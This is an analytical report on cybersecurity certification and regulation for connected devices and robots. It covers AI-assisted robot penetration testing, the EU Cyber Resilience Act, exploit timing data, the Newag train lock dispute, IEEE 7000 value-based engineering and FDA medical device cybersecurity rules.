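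In six of the nine flawed apps, the latest version was as bad as the certified one or worse. Wyze, which makes home cameras, said its newer version fixed the flaws, but the researchers found that its developers had only rearranged the code around them.

Even so, Mandal and colleagues could not show that any app broke the ioXt standard. The standard required developers to encrypt network traffic with verified connections "where possible" and testers to reject apps that asked for "excessive" permissions, but it defined neither term.

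### How laboratories earn their licences

The maker usually pays a commercial laboratory to evaluate its product. A regulator or standards body licenses the laboratory based on its facilities and procedures, not on how many flaws it finds.

Mandal and colleagues propose measuring how well a laboratory detects flaws before licensing it. A regulator could send the laboratory products with planted flaws, without saying which products those are. This would be much cheaper than replacing commercial laboratories with government ones, and it would give manufacturers who want a good test a way to choose a laboratory.

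The public expects far more from certificates than these results justify. Of 173 Americans surveyed for the study, 90% thought a certified app would be more secure than an uncertified one, and 94% would choose it to handle sensitive information. The questions described two otherwise identical apps, so the answers probably overstate how much certification matters when people shop for apps. Only 19 respondents knew of any relevant standards, and only two of the 11 certified apps included information for users about their certificates.

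### A humanoid and three household robots

Much of the published testing of robots comes from Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells robot security software. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1, the humanoid that another researcher had taken over from Bluetooth range. The robot had some real defences, including two layers of encryption for its configuration files, but the encryption used fixed keys. The robot also sent data from its cameras, microphones and other sensors to outside servers without telling its owner. *Cybersecurity AI*, a 2025 brief from Alias Robotics, found that several Unitree models shared the same keys.

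In March 2026 the company published tests of three more robots in another paper titled *Cybersecurity AI*. The company gave an AI tool only the name of each product, and people supervised the tool's work.

| Robot | Flaws | Main kinds of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 9 | Unprotected access to the machine, and login details shared by the whole fleet |
| Hypershell walking exoskeleton | 12 | No check on who connects, unsigned updates, exposed company passwords |
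| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | No check on who connects, and unsigned updates |

The testers could reach 267 machines using the mower's shared login details. They also found that anyone nearby could send motor commands to the exoskeleton, which might injure the wearer.

These are mostly elementary mistakes. The paper says that finding them would once have taken months of specialised research, but it estimates that human experts would need 33 hours, compared with about seven for the AI tool. Neither figure comes from a controlled comparison. A separate human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. For robots this insecure, AI therefore makes an attack faster and less dependent on expertise, but an expert could already have carried one out in a day.

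Hypershell refused to accept the findings and said it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports".

Other makers' robots have similar problems. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites an official Spanish advisory about several flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog from the American company Ghost Robotics. *Not an Accident* (2026) lists weaknesses found in the Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and internal messaging of commercial humanoids. It notes that researchers have paid little attention to the algorithms meant to keep humanoids safe, so the published flaws may not be the most dangerous ones.

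### Which rules applied to these robots

Few security rules covered these robots when researchers tested them. Makers had no duties yet under the Cyber Resilience Act or the Machinery Regulation. In the European Union, data protection law applied. The security rules for internet-connected radio equipment also applied, but only to units that reached the market from August 2025. Since April 2024, Britain has banned shared default passwords in consumer products and required makers to publish a contact for reporting flaws. If Hypershell sold its exoskeleton to British consumers, its refusal would be hard to reconcile with that law.

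The testers were looking for flaws, not checking compliance with any particular rule, so their results show what some makers sold under light regulation. The results can't show that the Cyber Resilience Act fails, but they would be a useful baseline if someone tested the same makers' products again after December 2027.

### The argument that AI breaks the Cyber Resilience Act

Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues in *Certifying Ghosts*, published in July, that the Act will fail even if makers obey it, because AI tools that find flaws cheaply will make one-time certification meaningless. The author's company, Alias Robotics, sells the product that the paper tests as a remedy.

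Mayoral-Vilches argues that the Act depends on four unstated premises. A premise "bends" if officials can cope by reinterpreting the existing law, and "breaks" if they need a new kind of rule.

| Premise | How AI challenges it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws takes scarce, skilled people | Tools find more flaws than a maker can fix | Bends, if makers fix the worst first and record why |
| A maker can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale | A tool may find a new one a week later | Breaks |
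| Attacks are rare enough to notice and report | Automated attacks become constant | Breaks |
| Fixes arrive before attackers strike | Attackers may need only hours | Breaks |

Suppose a mower passes its assessment with no known exploitable flaws, and the following week a better attack tool comes out that lets strangers take it over. The mower's paperwork is still in order, and only a substantial modification of the mower would trigger a new assessment.

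There is good evidence that AI can find flaws cheaply. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 86% of the planted flaws and 18 real ones, at about $152 per task. Mayoral-Vilches also cites lower benchmark success rates of 13% and 20%, but these date from 2025 and newer models do considerably better.

### How fast attackers exploit flaws

The paper's most dramatic figures concern the time between the publication of a flaw and its first exploitation. They come from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by the security executive Sergej Epp, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*. They match the table in Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*:

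| Year of flaw | Flaws counted | Median days to exploitation | Exploited by the day of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 31% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 54% |

The Clock counts only flaws that attackers are known to have used, about 1.5% of those published, so its median of zero doesn't mean that attackers immediately exploit half of all flaws.

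Recent years also look worse than they should because the data doesn't yet include flaws that attackers will exploit later. For example, attackers might behave the same way every year. Of every 100 flaws they eventually use, they might exploit 40 on the day of publication, 30 at an even rate over the next year, and 30 after that. The median time to exploitation for all 100 is about four months. But an analyst who checks after one year sees only 70 flaws, 40 of them exploited on the first day, and calculates a median of zero.

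The figures for early years have the opposite problem. The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws started in November 2021, so the date recorded for an older flaw may be long after the first attack. The Clock uses another source to correct for this, but its average for 2018 is still 830 days. Google's analysts measured 63 days for that year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud now puts the average at about minus seven days, which means attackers typically strike first. Both sources show a large fall to around zero, but the starting point may have been two months rather than two years.

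Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that the site of that name confuses several dates. A flaw may become public before it receives an official catalogue entry, and an attack between those dates can wrongly look like an attack on a secret flaw. For 2024, Jericho's own database lists 89 flaws exploited before disclosure, while the Clock lists 320. The objection is sound, although Jericho works on a commercial rival to the Clock's sources.

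Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges several of these problems, including that most of the fall happened before AI tools were good enough to cause it. The paper also repeats the analysis with European data but reports that 99.8% of those records also appear in the American catalogue, so the check is hardly independent.

None of these figures is specific to robots. A published fix also works only once it is installed, and Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* reports that most large organisations need about five months to halve their open exposure. A hospital that patches this slowly gains little protection if attackers need five days to exploit a vulnerability rather than none.

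### What the Act requires after sale

Mayoral-Vilches is right that the Act normally requires only one assessment, but the maker must also keep its risk assessment up to date, test regularly and fix flaws without delay throughout the support period. If a new tool finds a way into the mower a week after launch, the maker has to deal with it. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, also describe the Act as an obligation over a product's whole life.

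The premise about known flaws therefore seems weakened but still workable. Cheap AI tools leave makers little excuse for not knowing about flaws, and official guidance could state that regular testing includes running the tools that any attacker can download. Mayoral-Vilches proposes a more formal version, in which officials would publish and periodically update a model of what attackers can do.

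If attacks were constant, the reporting duty might also bring authorities too many reports, but they would still learn which products were under attack.

The argument about fixes is much stronger. A duty to fix flaws cannot help when attackers exploit a flaw before the maker learns of it. The duty also ends with the support period, after which AI tools will go on finding flaws in robots that nobody has to update. In both cases, a separate controller, like the one that stops the delivery robot at the kerb, would still limit the harm.

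Mayoral-Vilches makes six predictions and says what would prove each one wrong. One prediction is that people will publicly challenge the value of one-time assessment after an AI tool compromises many compliant products that their makers haven't modified. It fails if the first official review of the Act still treats one-time assessment as adequate despite documented attacks of that kind.

### AI for defenders

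Defenders can use the same tools. Mayoral-Vilches cites 23 contests in which AI defenders patched 54.3% of flaws, while AI attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of attempts. These rates aren't directly comparable because they measure different tasks. When defenders also had to keep services running and stop every intrusion, the difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from chance.

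The paper then tests Alias Robotics' own product, the Robot Immune System, which runs an AI defender on the robot. The defender cut the share of objectives that an AI attacker achieved from 79% to 14% on the Unitree humanoid and from 75% to 8% on the Hookii mower. However, Alias Robotics supplied both the attacker and the defender, and the paper describes the defender's response times as illustrative. The paper also reports 38 flaws in the mower, although the company's earlier study found nine in the mower and 38 across all three robots.

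The choice of comparison is a more serious problem. The undefended robots had shared keys and login details, so almost any competent defence would have helped. A fairer test would compare the product with the same robots after their makers had given each unit its own credentials and protected the exposed connections. Those repairs might stop most of the attacks without an AI agent on every mower.

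Manufacturers probably gain most from AI security testing by doing it before they sell a product. They have the source code, which attackers usually lack, and can start earlier. The AI tool took only about seven hours to test three robots, so a small company could run one before every release. The company would still need engineers to decide which findings matter and to fix them.

### One test, regular tests or constant monitoring

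Suppose someone discovers a new way into a robot at a random moment, and the maker needs two months to write a fix and get it installed. If testers re-examine the robot every *T* months and always find the problem, the robot stays exposed for an average of *T*/2 + 2 months. Suppose also that each test costs $20,000:

| Design | Average exposure | Yearly cost per robot, fleet of 10,000 | Yearly cost per robot, fleet of 500 |
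|---|---|---|---|
| One test before sale | Until someone else reports the flaw | None after sale | None after sale |
| Yearly retest | 8 months | $2 | $40 |
| Monthly retest | 2.5 months | $24 | $480 |
| Constant monitoring | About 2 months | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool |

Moving from yearly to monthly tests greatly shortens the time a robot is exposed, but moving from monthly tests to constant monitoring shortens it by only two more weeks. If the maker halves the time it takes to deliver a fix, monthly testing leaves the robot exposed for 1.5 months, which is shorter than with constant monitoring and slow updates. Monthly tests at $20,000 would be far too expensive for a small maker, but an AI tool that cut the cost to $1,000 would reduce the price for the smaller fleet to $24 per robot.

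A single test before sale gives a clear result, so the maker knows whether it may sell the robot and customs officers can check the paperwork. But *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (2025) notes that nobody has settled whether to certify a device or a device with one particular version of its software. The next update would make a certificate for one version obsolete, while a certificate for the device could leave customers running software that nobody tested.

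Regular retesting covers new product versions, but companies can prepare for it. Stevens and colleagues report that organisations often delay repairs until shortly before an inspection. An assessor of card payment security told them that companies typically assign one or two employees to repairs full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Inspectors can avoid this by giving no notice and buying test robots from ordinary shops.

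Some constant monitoring works from outside the device. *CERTIoT-6G* (2026), which proposes continuous certification, describes an earlier system, COPSEC, that automatically probes devices from the point where a local network meets the internet, then compares the results with security guidelines. Such a system could detect a mower sending its location unencrypted, but it would probably miss a flaw like Pudu's, which was in the maker's server.

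An agent inside the robot can monitor more, but it needs extensive access, which makes it a valuable target. It may also collect data about people nearby. If the maker chooses and pays the monitoring company, that company has the same reason to be lenient as a commercial laboratory does.

For a robot lawnmower, a basic test before sale, occasional unannounced retests and quick updates are probably enough. Constant monitoring makes more sense for a robotaxi fleet, because one attack could injure many people and the operator already watches its vehicles. In either case, cheap AI testing could make authorities less dependent on laboratories paid by manufacturers. An authority could buy robots from a shop, test them itself with an AI tool and send the manufacturer a list of flaws to fix.

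## How ethical requirements are built into engineering

Security testers look for ways strangers could take over a machine, so they have little reason to report a function the maker added on purpose. A household robot that sends video of its owner's kitchen to the maker over a well-encrypted link could easily pass a security test.

Security engineering protects a system from unauthorised people, and the maker usually decides who counts as authorised. In a threat analysis, an independent mechanic who plugs a laptop into a train looks much like a saboteur. Engineers are also unlikely to list their own employer as a threat. A well-protected machine can therefore still benefit its maker while harming its users.

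### Monitoring inside cars

UN Regulation No. 155 requires vehicle makers to be able to detect attacks from their vehicles' data and logs, which gives them a good reason to collect data. But the connection they use to collect it can carry much more data than is needed to detect attacks.

*38c3*, an account of a hacker congress in Hamburg in December 2024, describes how researchers reached Volkswagen's customer data. Someone had left a debugging feature switched on, which let the researchers download a server's memory. In it they found digital tokens that let them impersonate any user and open the company's cloud storage. The storage held owners' email addresses, some phone numbers, and records of where cars had been over long periods.

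This was an ordinary security failure, and switching off the feature would have prevented attackers from getting in that way. But Volkswagen would still have had the location records, and it is unclear why the company collected them. Engineers can usually detect an attack on a car's brakes without such records.

Keeping less data helps both privacy and security, since nobody can steal records that the maker never kept. The two goals conflict when the data helps to catch attackers, as footage from a delivery robot's cameras does.

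### The Polish trains

In 2017 the Polish manufacturer Newag delivered 11 Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional operator. Four years later the operator hired an independent workshop, SPS, to overhaul them. Trains that SPS had serviced would not start, so SPS brought in security researchers from the group Dragon Sector.

The researchers concluded that the trains' software contained deliberate locks. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*, written by campaigners for the right to repair, reports that an early version disabled a train after it stood still for ten days. A later version waited 21 days and checked whether the train was near a known workshop. Trains in one batch switched off as they passed through the station in Mińsk Mazowiecki, where another bidder for the overhaul is based.

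In *Newag admits*, Woźniak describes a train that locked itself every year from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021. Redford, q3k and MrTick, the researchers who examined the trains, report in *We've not been trained for this* that operators said they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, a job that took Newag ten minutes.

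In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Is the Polish railway safe?"), Newag denies ever introducing anything meant to cause breakdowns or to stop competitors from servicing its trains. It says that servicing is only about 5% of its business and that breakdowns would damage the reputation for reliability that helps it sell new trains. It blames Koleje Dolnośląskie for never buying a licence for the control software and for choosing a workshop on price alone. It also blames SPS for taking on a major overhaul without checking that it had the software it needed. It argues that outsiders who interfere with a control system endanger passengers, and that any train they have touched should stay out of service until someone with a licence has checked it.

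Newag's concern about safety is reasonable, because a badly altered train can kill people. But its account leaves a lot unexplained. iFixit reports that two trains still waiting to go to SPS failed in the same way as the ones already there, so faulty servicing can't be the cause. Poland's computer emergency response team found the researchers' conclusions trustworthy. Newag had suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software, but Woźniak reports that Newag states in its own copyright lawsuit that the researchers installed no modified software. They had changed only stored settings. They left the date-locked train as it was, because unlocking it would have required altering and recertifying the software.

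There is strong evidence that the locks existed, but weaker evidence about who ordered them and why. By December 2024 there had been six official investigations, two of them criminal. *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*, an audit by Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau, concerned a contract for 17 other Newag trains. Newag has sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw and Gdańsk for a total of about 11.6 million złoty, or just over $3 million.

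Part of the legal dispute concerns reverse engineering. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors, and may disable a function that stops it from working properly. Newag argues that neither the operator nor SPS lawfully held the control software, and that the researchers had no right to decompile it because they left it unchanged and so corrected no error. This second argument would have the odd effect of encouraging researchers to alter a passenger train's control software, since doing so would give them a better defence.

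Newag has recommended putting seals on trains' diagnostic connectors and checking that nobody has changed the control software. These are sensible defences against sabotage, but if the researchers are right about the locks in that software, the same measures would also have protected the locks.

An operator could have the seals and still choose which workshop services its trains. The maker would have to disclose every condition that prevents a train from starting, and give any competent workshop the operator chooses a way to open the seals that logs each use. To test this, such a workshop could service a train without the maker's help, leave it standing for 30 days, and then try to start it with different clock settings and reported positions.

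Newag and Woźniak both think purchase contracts should settle access to software. Newag says the Polish rail regulator repeatedly told operators to do this. Woźniak wants public buyers to receive the source code, full documentation and a licence that lets their contractors modify the software. Both positions imply that Koleje Dolnośląskie should have settled access before it bought the trains.

### IEEE 7000, step by step

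The engineers' association IEEE (2021) published IEEE 7000 to help organisations deal with conflicts like these while they are still planning a product. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains how the standard works. Spiekermann and Winkler both helped to write the standard, and Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group responsible for it, so their account is well informed but hardly neutral.

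Suppose the maker of the hospital delivery robot decides to follow the standard. Its managers must first commit enough time and money and agree to involve a wide group of stakeholders. They appoint a "Value Lead", who knows some moral philosophy and some engineering, to guide the discussions. The team describes where the robot will go and who will encounter it, including pharmacists, patients, remote staff, and pedestrians who have not agreed to share the pavement with it.

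The team and the stakeholders then answer questions based on three moral theories:

- Utilitarianism: What good and harm would result if many people used the robot?
- Virtue ethics: How would it affect people's character in the long run?
- Duty ethics: Which principles do team members consider too important for society to lose?

If the robot will work in a culture with a different ethical tradition, the standard encourages a further question drawn from that tradition.

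A pharmacist might mention the time saved, and a pedestrian might object to being filmed. The team groups the answers under core values, such as privacy, and more specific "value qualities", such as "nobody can identify me from the video". It then uses law and philosophy to add what the answers missed. For example, the pedestrian may not have thought of asking to see the video, but European data protection law gives people the right to access their data.

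Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. They consider whether stakeholders agree that the robot is good for society and whether the company is using people merely as a means to an end. They also consider whether the company's leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking and whether the company can commit to it as part of its business mission. The remaining criteria cover the environment, the company's own stated principles and existing ethical guidelines. Privacy should move up the ranking because of legal rights, even if the stakeholders put it low.

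Spiekermann and Winkler say the method doesn't treat core values as trade-offs, but ranking values only puts them in order. If privacy ranks above detecting tampering, someone still has to decide how many days of video a hospital may keep.

The team turns each value quality into an ethical value requirement, worded so that engineers can implement and test it. Some requirements concern the organisation rather than the machine. In one of Spiekermann and Winkler's examples, a shop's app lets customers call for help, so the shop must employ enough staff to answer.

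For each technical requirement, engineers identify what could prevent the robot from meeting it and design a control against that threat. Where the stakes are high, they also rate the possible damage and its likelihood, and record the remaining risk. This process resembles a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), except that the threats can also come from within the manufacturer, for example from its marketing department.

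Finally, the team records the links from each value to its requirements, threats and controls in a numbered Value Register, which it keeps updating after launch. If pedestrians start covering their faces when the robot passes, for example, the team should reopen the analysis.

### The delivery robot's cameras

The robot's cameras can show who forced open the medicine compartment or plugged something into a debug port. They also record passers-by on the pavement. If each robot works ten hours a day and the hospital keeps all the video for 30 days, the hospital will hold footage from 300 hours of operation per robot.

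Most of that video is useless for security. Sensors on the lid and the ports can raise an alarm, and the robot can then save the video from 30 seconds before the alarm to 30 seconds after it. The hospital inspects each robot once a week, so it must keep each clip for at least seven days. The team chooses ten days to allow for holidays. With two alarms a day, most of them false, the hospital would hold 20 minutes of video per robot.

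The team writes four requirements:

| Subject | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| On-device processing | The robot checks for tampering itself, overwrites video after 30 seconds, and saves a clip only after an alarm | Drive it past volunteers for a day without tampering, then search its storage and outgoing data for pictures of them |
| Retention | The system deletes each clip after ten days, including backups, unless a named manager opens an investigation | Set off an alarm, wait 11 days, then search the robot, the servers and the backups |
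| Access | Only two hospital security officers can open clips, and a log records every attempt | Try from a nurse's account and the maker's administrator account, then check that both attempts failed and appear in the log |
| Change of purpose | No update can relax these limits without the hospital's approval | Offer the robot an update signed by the maker that keeps clips for 60 days, and see whether it refuses |

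The robot encrypts its outgoing data, so the tester needs keys from the maker to see whether it contains pictures.

The requirement about updates addresses a threat that an ordinary security analysis would probably miss. The maker might later want the video to train its driving software, and could get it through a properly signed update. A hospital manager might also want to use the cameras to see how long nurses spend outside.

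These limits make the robot slightly less secure. If someone attaches a device to the underside without setting off a sensor, there will be no clip of it, whereas 30 days of video might have shown who did it. The hospital can recover some of that protection by checking the robot's seals and software every night at its charging dock, which would reveal the tampering but not the culprit. The team has to decide whether identifying a few more culprits justifies filming thousands of innocent people, and it probably doesn't for medicines of ordinary value.

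Staff need live video to drive a stuck robot remotely, so the on-device requirement needs an exception for streams that nobody records. After a collision, an injured cyclist and investigators would want the video preserved. A collision should trigger a clip, just as tampering does, and an investigation should suspend deletion of the clip.

A single entry in the register might list privacy, the requirement that "nobody keeps video of me", the ten-day limit, the threat that backups keep extra copies, the control that excludes clips from long-term backups, and the result of the 11-day test. An auditor could repeat that test without knowing any moral philosophy.

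### BS 8611, IEEE 7001 and value sensitive design

BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots first published in 2016, adapts the hazard analysis that safety engineers already use. It treats ethical harm as anything likely to damage psychological, social or environmental well-being. Engineers work through a list of ethical hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy and overdependence on a robot. They judge how many people each hazard could affect and how badly, then choose how to reduce it and how to check that they have. For the delivery robot, they would start from "loss of privacy" and probably arrive at similar limits on video. A list is quick to use and helps engineers remember common problems, but they are less likely to find a problem specific to one hospital this way.

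IEEE 7001 deals only with transparency. Chance and colleagues explain that it sets measurable, testable levels for five groups of stakeholders, including users, the public, accident investigators and safety certifiers. A company can use the levels to specify a new system or assess an existing one. For users, a low level requires little more than good documentation. At a higher level, the user can ask the machine why it has just done something. At a still higher level, the user can ask what it would do in a given situation.

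That would have been very useful to Koleje Dolnośląskie, whose staff could have queried a train to find out why it wouldn't start. But transparency doesn't limit what a machine may do. A robot that filmed everyone and kept the video for ten years could reach a high level of transparency if it explained this clearly.

Value sensitive design, a research approach that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, is older than any of these standards. Designers alternate between analysing what a value means, studying how people experience it, and examining how technical choices support or obstruct it. They consider indirect stakeholders, such as passers-by, as well as users. Spiekermann and Winkler credit the approach with more than 200 case studies, but complain that it has no strict process for companies to follow. This flexibility suits a research team exploring a new kind of robot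 better than a supplier that has to prove to a customer that it did the work.

| Method | Starting point | Main result | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | Values raised by stakeholders | Ranked values and traceable requirements | Whether the process is complete, and whether the product passes its own tests |
| BS 8611 | A list of ethical hazards | Risks and ways to reduce them | Whether the maker considered each hazard |
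| IEEE 7001 | Groups that need explanations | A transparency level for each group | Whether the system reaches that level |
| Value sensitive design | Values of direct and indirect stakeholders | A better understanding of design choices | No fixed criterion |

A company could reasonably combine these standards, for example by using BS 8611's list of ethical hazards to check whether its stakeholders had overlooked anything, and IEEE 7001 to write the requirements on explanation.

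### Telling developers to be ethical

The simplest alternative to these methods is to give engineers a code of ethics. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They randomly assigned 78 participants to see the code and read that it was the backbone of the company's culture. The other 90 read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

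Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas and chose one of two actions or "unsure". In one dilemma, they could copy work data to a personal drive or stay late at the office. About 84% of the professionals chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. The result held when the analysis left out two students who had apparently not read the full code.

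The experiment is good evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals and opinion evenly divided, a simple test would need a gap of about 27 percentage points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment tested what the code adds to that general statement. Several similar studies in other professions found that codes reduced unethical choices, and others found no effect.

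One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards would have built such software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students would have, as would 42 of the 105 professionals. A vivid example may teach more than a code of ethics does, but the students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may also be more cautious.

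### Comparing value-based with ordinary planning

Bednar and Spiekermann compared value-based product planning with ordinary planning in three case studies. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, each stakeholder identified 16 to 19 values on average. For a Viennese telemedicine start-up, innovation management students listed 54 distinct ways the service could harm people's values and 63 ways it could support them. Value-based planning revealed ten times as many potential harms as ordinary planning and produced many more product ideas.

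People who are asked about harm can be expected to think of more harms. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary planners the same amount of time and one extra instruction, such as "List everything that could go wrong for anyone affected". The counts also don't show how many of the 54 harms were serious, or whether anyone changed the product because of them. Spiekermann helped create both the method and the comparison.

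There is little evidence about real products. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told the researchers that the method would bring an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, and that he would definitely use it again. This is one user's estimate, given in an interview with the method's developers. In a telemedicine case, managers were less willing to change course because they had already fixed the purpose of the business. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), an earlier paper setting out the method, described its success as "unknown". It still seems to be unknown, since no published study compares finished products made with and without IEEE 7000.

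Field studies suggest that practitioners may find it harder to resolve ethical problems than to notice them. For *It's About Power* (2023), Widder and colleagues collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and interviewed 21 people who worked in software. Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to the existence of their whole industry, but they often lacked the power to resolve them because of insecure jobs and their employers' incentives. People with strong concerns may have been more willing to take part, so the study doesn't show how common such concerns are. Interviews may also miss what people are reluctant to discuss. In McNamara and colleagues' pilot interviews, some people seemed uncomfortable discussing their own ethical decisions, so the researchers switched to an online questionnaire.

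### Objections and replies

Critics call words like "privacy" and "dignity" too vague for engineering. The camera requirements answer much of this complaint, because a tester can check whether a clip still exists after 11 days. But the number ten came from an inspection schedule, and stakeholders who agree about privacy could still disagree about the number. The standard gives little help with such choices. Its international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), states that it has no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. Dignity is even harder to turn into a testable requirement. A team that can test only part of what a value means should record which part it left out.

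Another objection is that the people taking part may not represent the people affected. Spiekermann and Winkler describe two groups of students who studied a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list of common ethical principles and named privacy as the most important issue. The other group visited the shop and found that customers cared more about getting help. Spiekermann and Winkler take this as a warning against ready-made lists. It also shows that the answer depends heavily on whom a team asks. Unlike the shoppers, who got help in exchange for their location, a pedestrian filmed by a hospital robot gets nothing in return.

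The standard's supporters want a discussion like the one the philosopher Jürgen Habermas described, in which everyone affected can speak and the better argument wins. In practice, the maker chooses whom to invite. In *Towards human centred threat assessment*, May-Chahal, Deville and colleagues doubt that industry alone can set socially responsive standards for autonomous systems. The road users they surveyed had little confidence in the safety of self-driving vehicles and lacked trust in business and government. Makers could cheaply improve the discussion by interviewing randomly chosen people on the robot's route and letting the hospital or local council pick some of the representatives.

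May-Chahal and colleagues also ask how companies can treat ethics as more than a "tick box". A Value Register is as easy to fill in after the fact as a threat analysis, and a company could record 60 values without changing any code. Traceability helps only if an outsider uses it. An examiner could pick a highly ranked value, follow it to a requirement and run the test. If the value leads only to a training course or a poster, the company has probably not built it into the system.

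The most serious objection is that the Value Lead lacks authority. McNamara and colleagues note that Volkswagen engineers objected to their managers about the test-evading software before the emissions scandal became public, but did not go to the authorities. A Value Lead might have no more success. IEEE 7000 describes the Value Lead as an expert and facilitator, and specifically not as the person in charge of ethics. Defenders reply that ethics then remains everyone's job, and that leaders must accept personal responsibility for how values are ranked. This works if the leaders are conscientious. Otherwise, the method needs a rule that the robot cannot ship until it passes the tests for its highest-ranked values, and someone outside the product team who can enforce that rule.

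### Whether any of this is binding

None of the UN, European, American or Chinese rules on vehicles and connected products discussed in earlier sections requires a maker to use IEEE 7000, IEEE 7001, BS 8611 or value sensitive design. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act come from three European bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. IEEE is not one of them, but its work could still have an indirect effect. *AI Watch*, a study for the Commission, found that several IEEE documents contained technical material highly relevant to the Act, and offered its analysis to the people writing the European standards.

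The law requires particular results more often than particular methods. European data protection law requires organisations to build privacy into systems that process personal data, and to assess the impact beforehand when the risk to people is high. A 2019 EU vehicle safety regulation goes further for systems that detect drowsy or distracted drivers, which must process data in a closed loop, delete it immediately afterwards and never make it available to third parties. These rules are very close to the on-device requirement for the delivery robot, and car makers must follow them whether or not they have discussed virtue ethics.

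Newag points out that the rules giving independent workshops access to cars have no equivalent for trains, so a train operator has only the repair rights it negotiated.

Purchase contracts could make any of these methods binding. Some may already do so, but many contracts are never made public. A buyer that requires only "compliance with IEEE 7000" would get a process and a register, but its robot might still keep video for a year. The hospital would do better to copy the four camera requirements into its contract and withhold part of the price until its own tester has completed the 11-day check.

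## Lessons from medical devices, electricity and aviation

Regulators of medical devices, power grids and airliners had to deal with hackable machines before robotaxis were in public use. The history of these sectors can show how a rule changed what organisations did, what side effects it had and in what order things happened. It can't show what would have happened without the rule, because there is no comparison case, such as a second American power grid that wasn't subject to it. The best-known cases are also likely to be unusual, since few people write about rules that worked without incident.

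### Medical devices: from advice to law

In 2011 the security researcher Jay Radcliffe demonstrated flaws in his own insulin pump at a hacker conference, according to *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025). In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may go on sale, published guidance on the security information that manufacturers should submit. In 2016 it published guidance on devices already in use.

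FDA guidance only makes recommendations, so the agency's staff had no firm basis for turning away device makers that ignored its advice on security. Reviewers often asked for more detail about security, but PubKGroup reports that government inspectors found no cybersecurity item in the checklists the agency used to screen applications for completeness.

Congress changed this in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the main law on medical devices. The section took effect on 29 March 2023. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the current guidance, explains what the maker of a "cyber device" must now do:

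- Submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them.
- Have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure.
- Issue patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks.
- Provide a software bill of materials.

The FDA can refuse to accept an application that lacks this information, although RAPS reports that the agency did not intend to refuse any on this ground alone before October 2023.

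A cyber device is one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly, so a USB port is enough, even if technicians use it only for servicing. FDA guidance also recommends testing devices regularly after release, for example once a year, and giving customers the software bill of materials. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not require manufacturers to share this bill with customers.

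The law's biggest gap is old equipment. According to Healthcare IT News' *It's time FDA and CISA update their medical device agreement, says GAO*, the new duties don't apply to a device whose maker applied before March 2023 unless the maker submits a new application for changes to it. A hospital may use an MRI scanner for decades, long after the maker has stopped updating it.

### What product summaries reveal

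*Cybersecurity features of digital medical devices* (Stern, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) examined the FDA's public product summaries for devices approved from 2002 to 2016. About 14% of the devices contained software, and only 2.1% of those had a summary that mentioned cybersecurity. The share averaged 1.4% in the first decade and reached 5.5% in 2015 and 2016.

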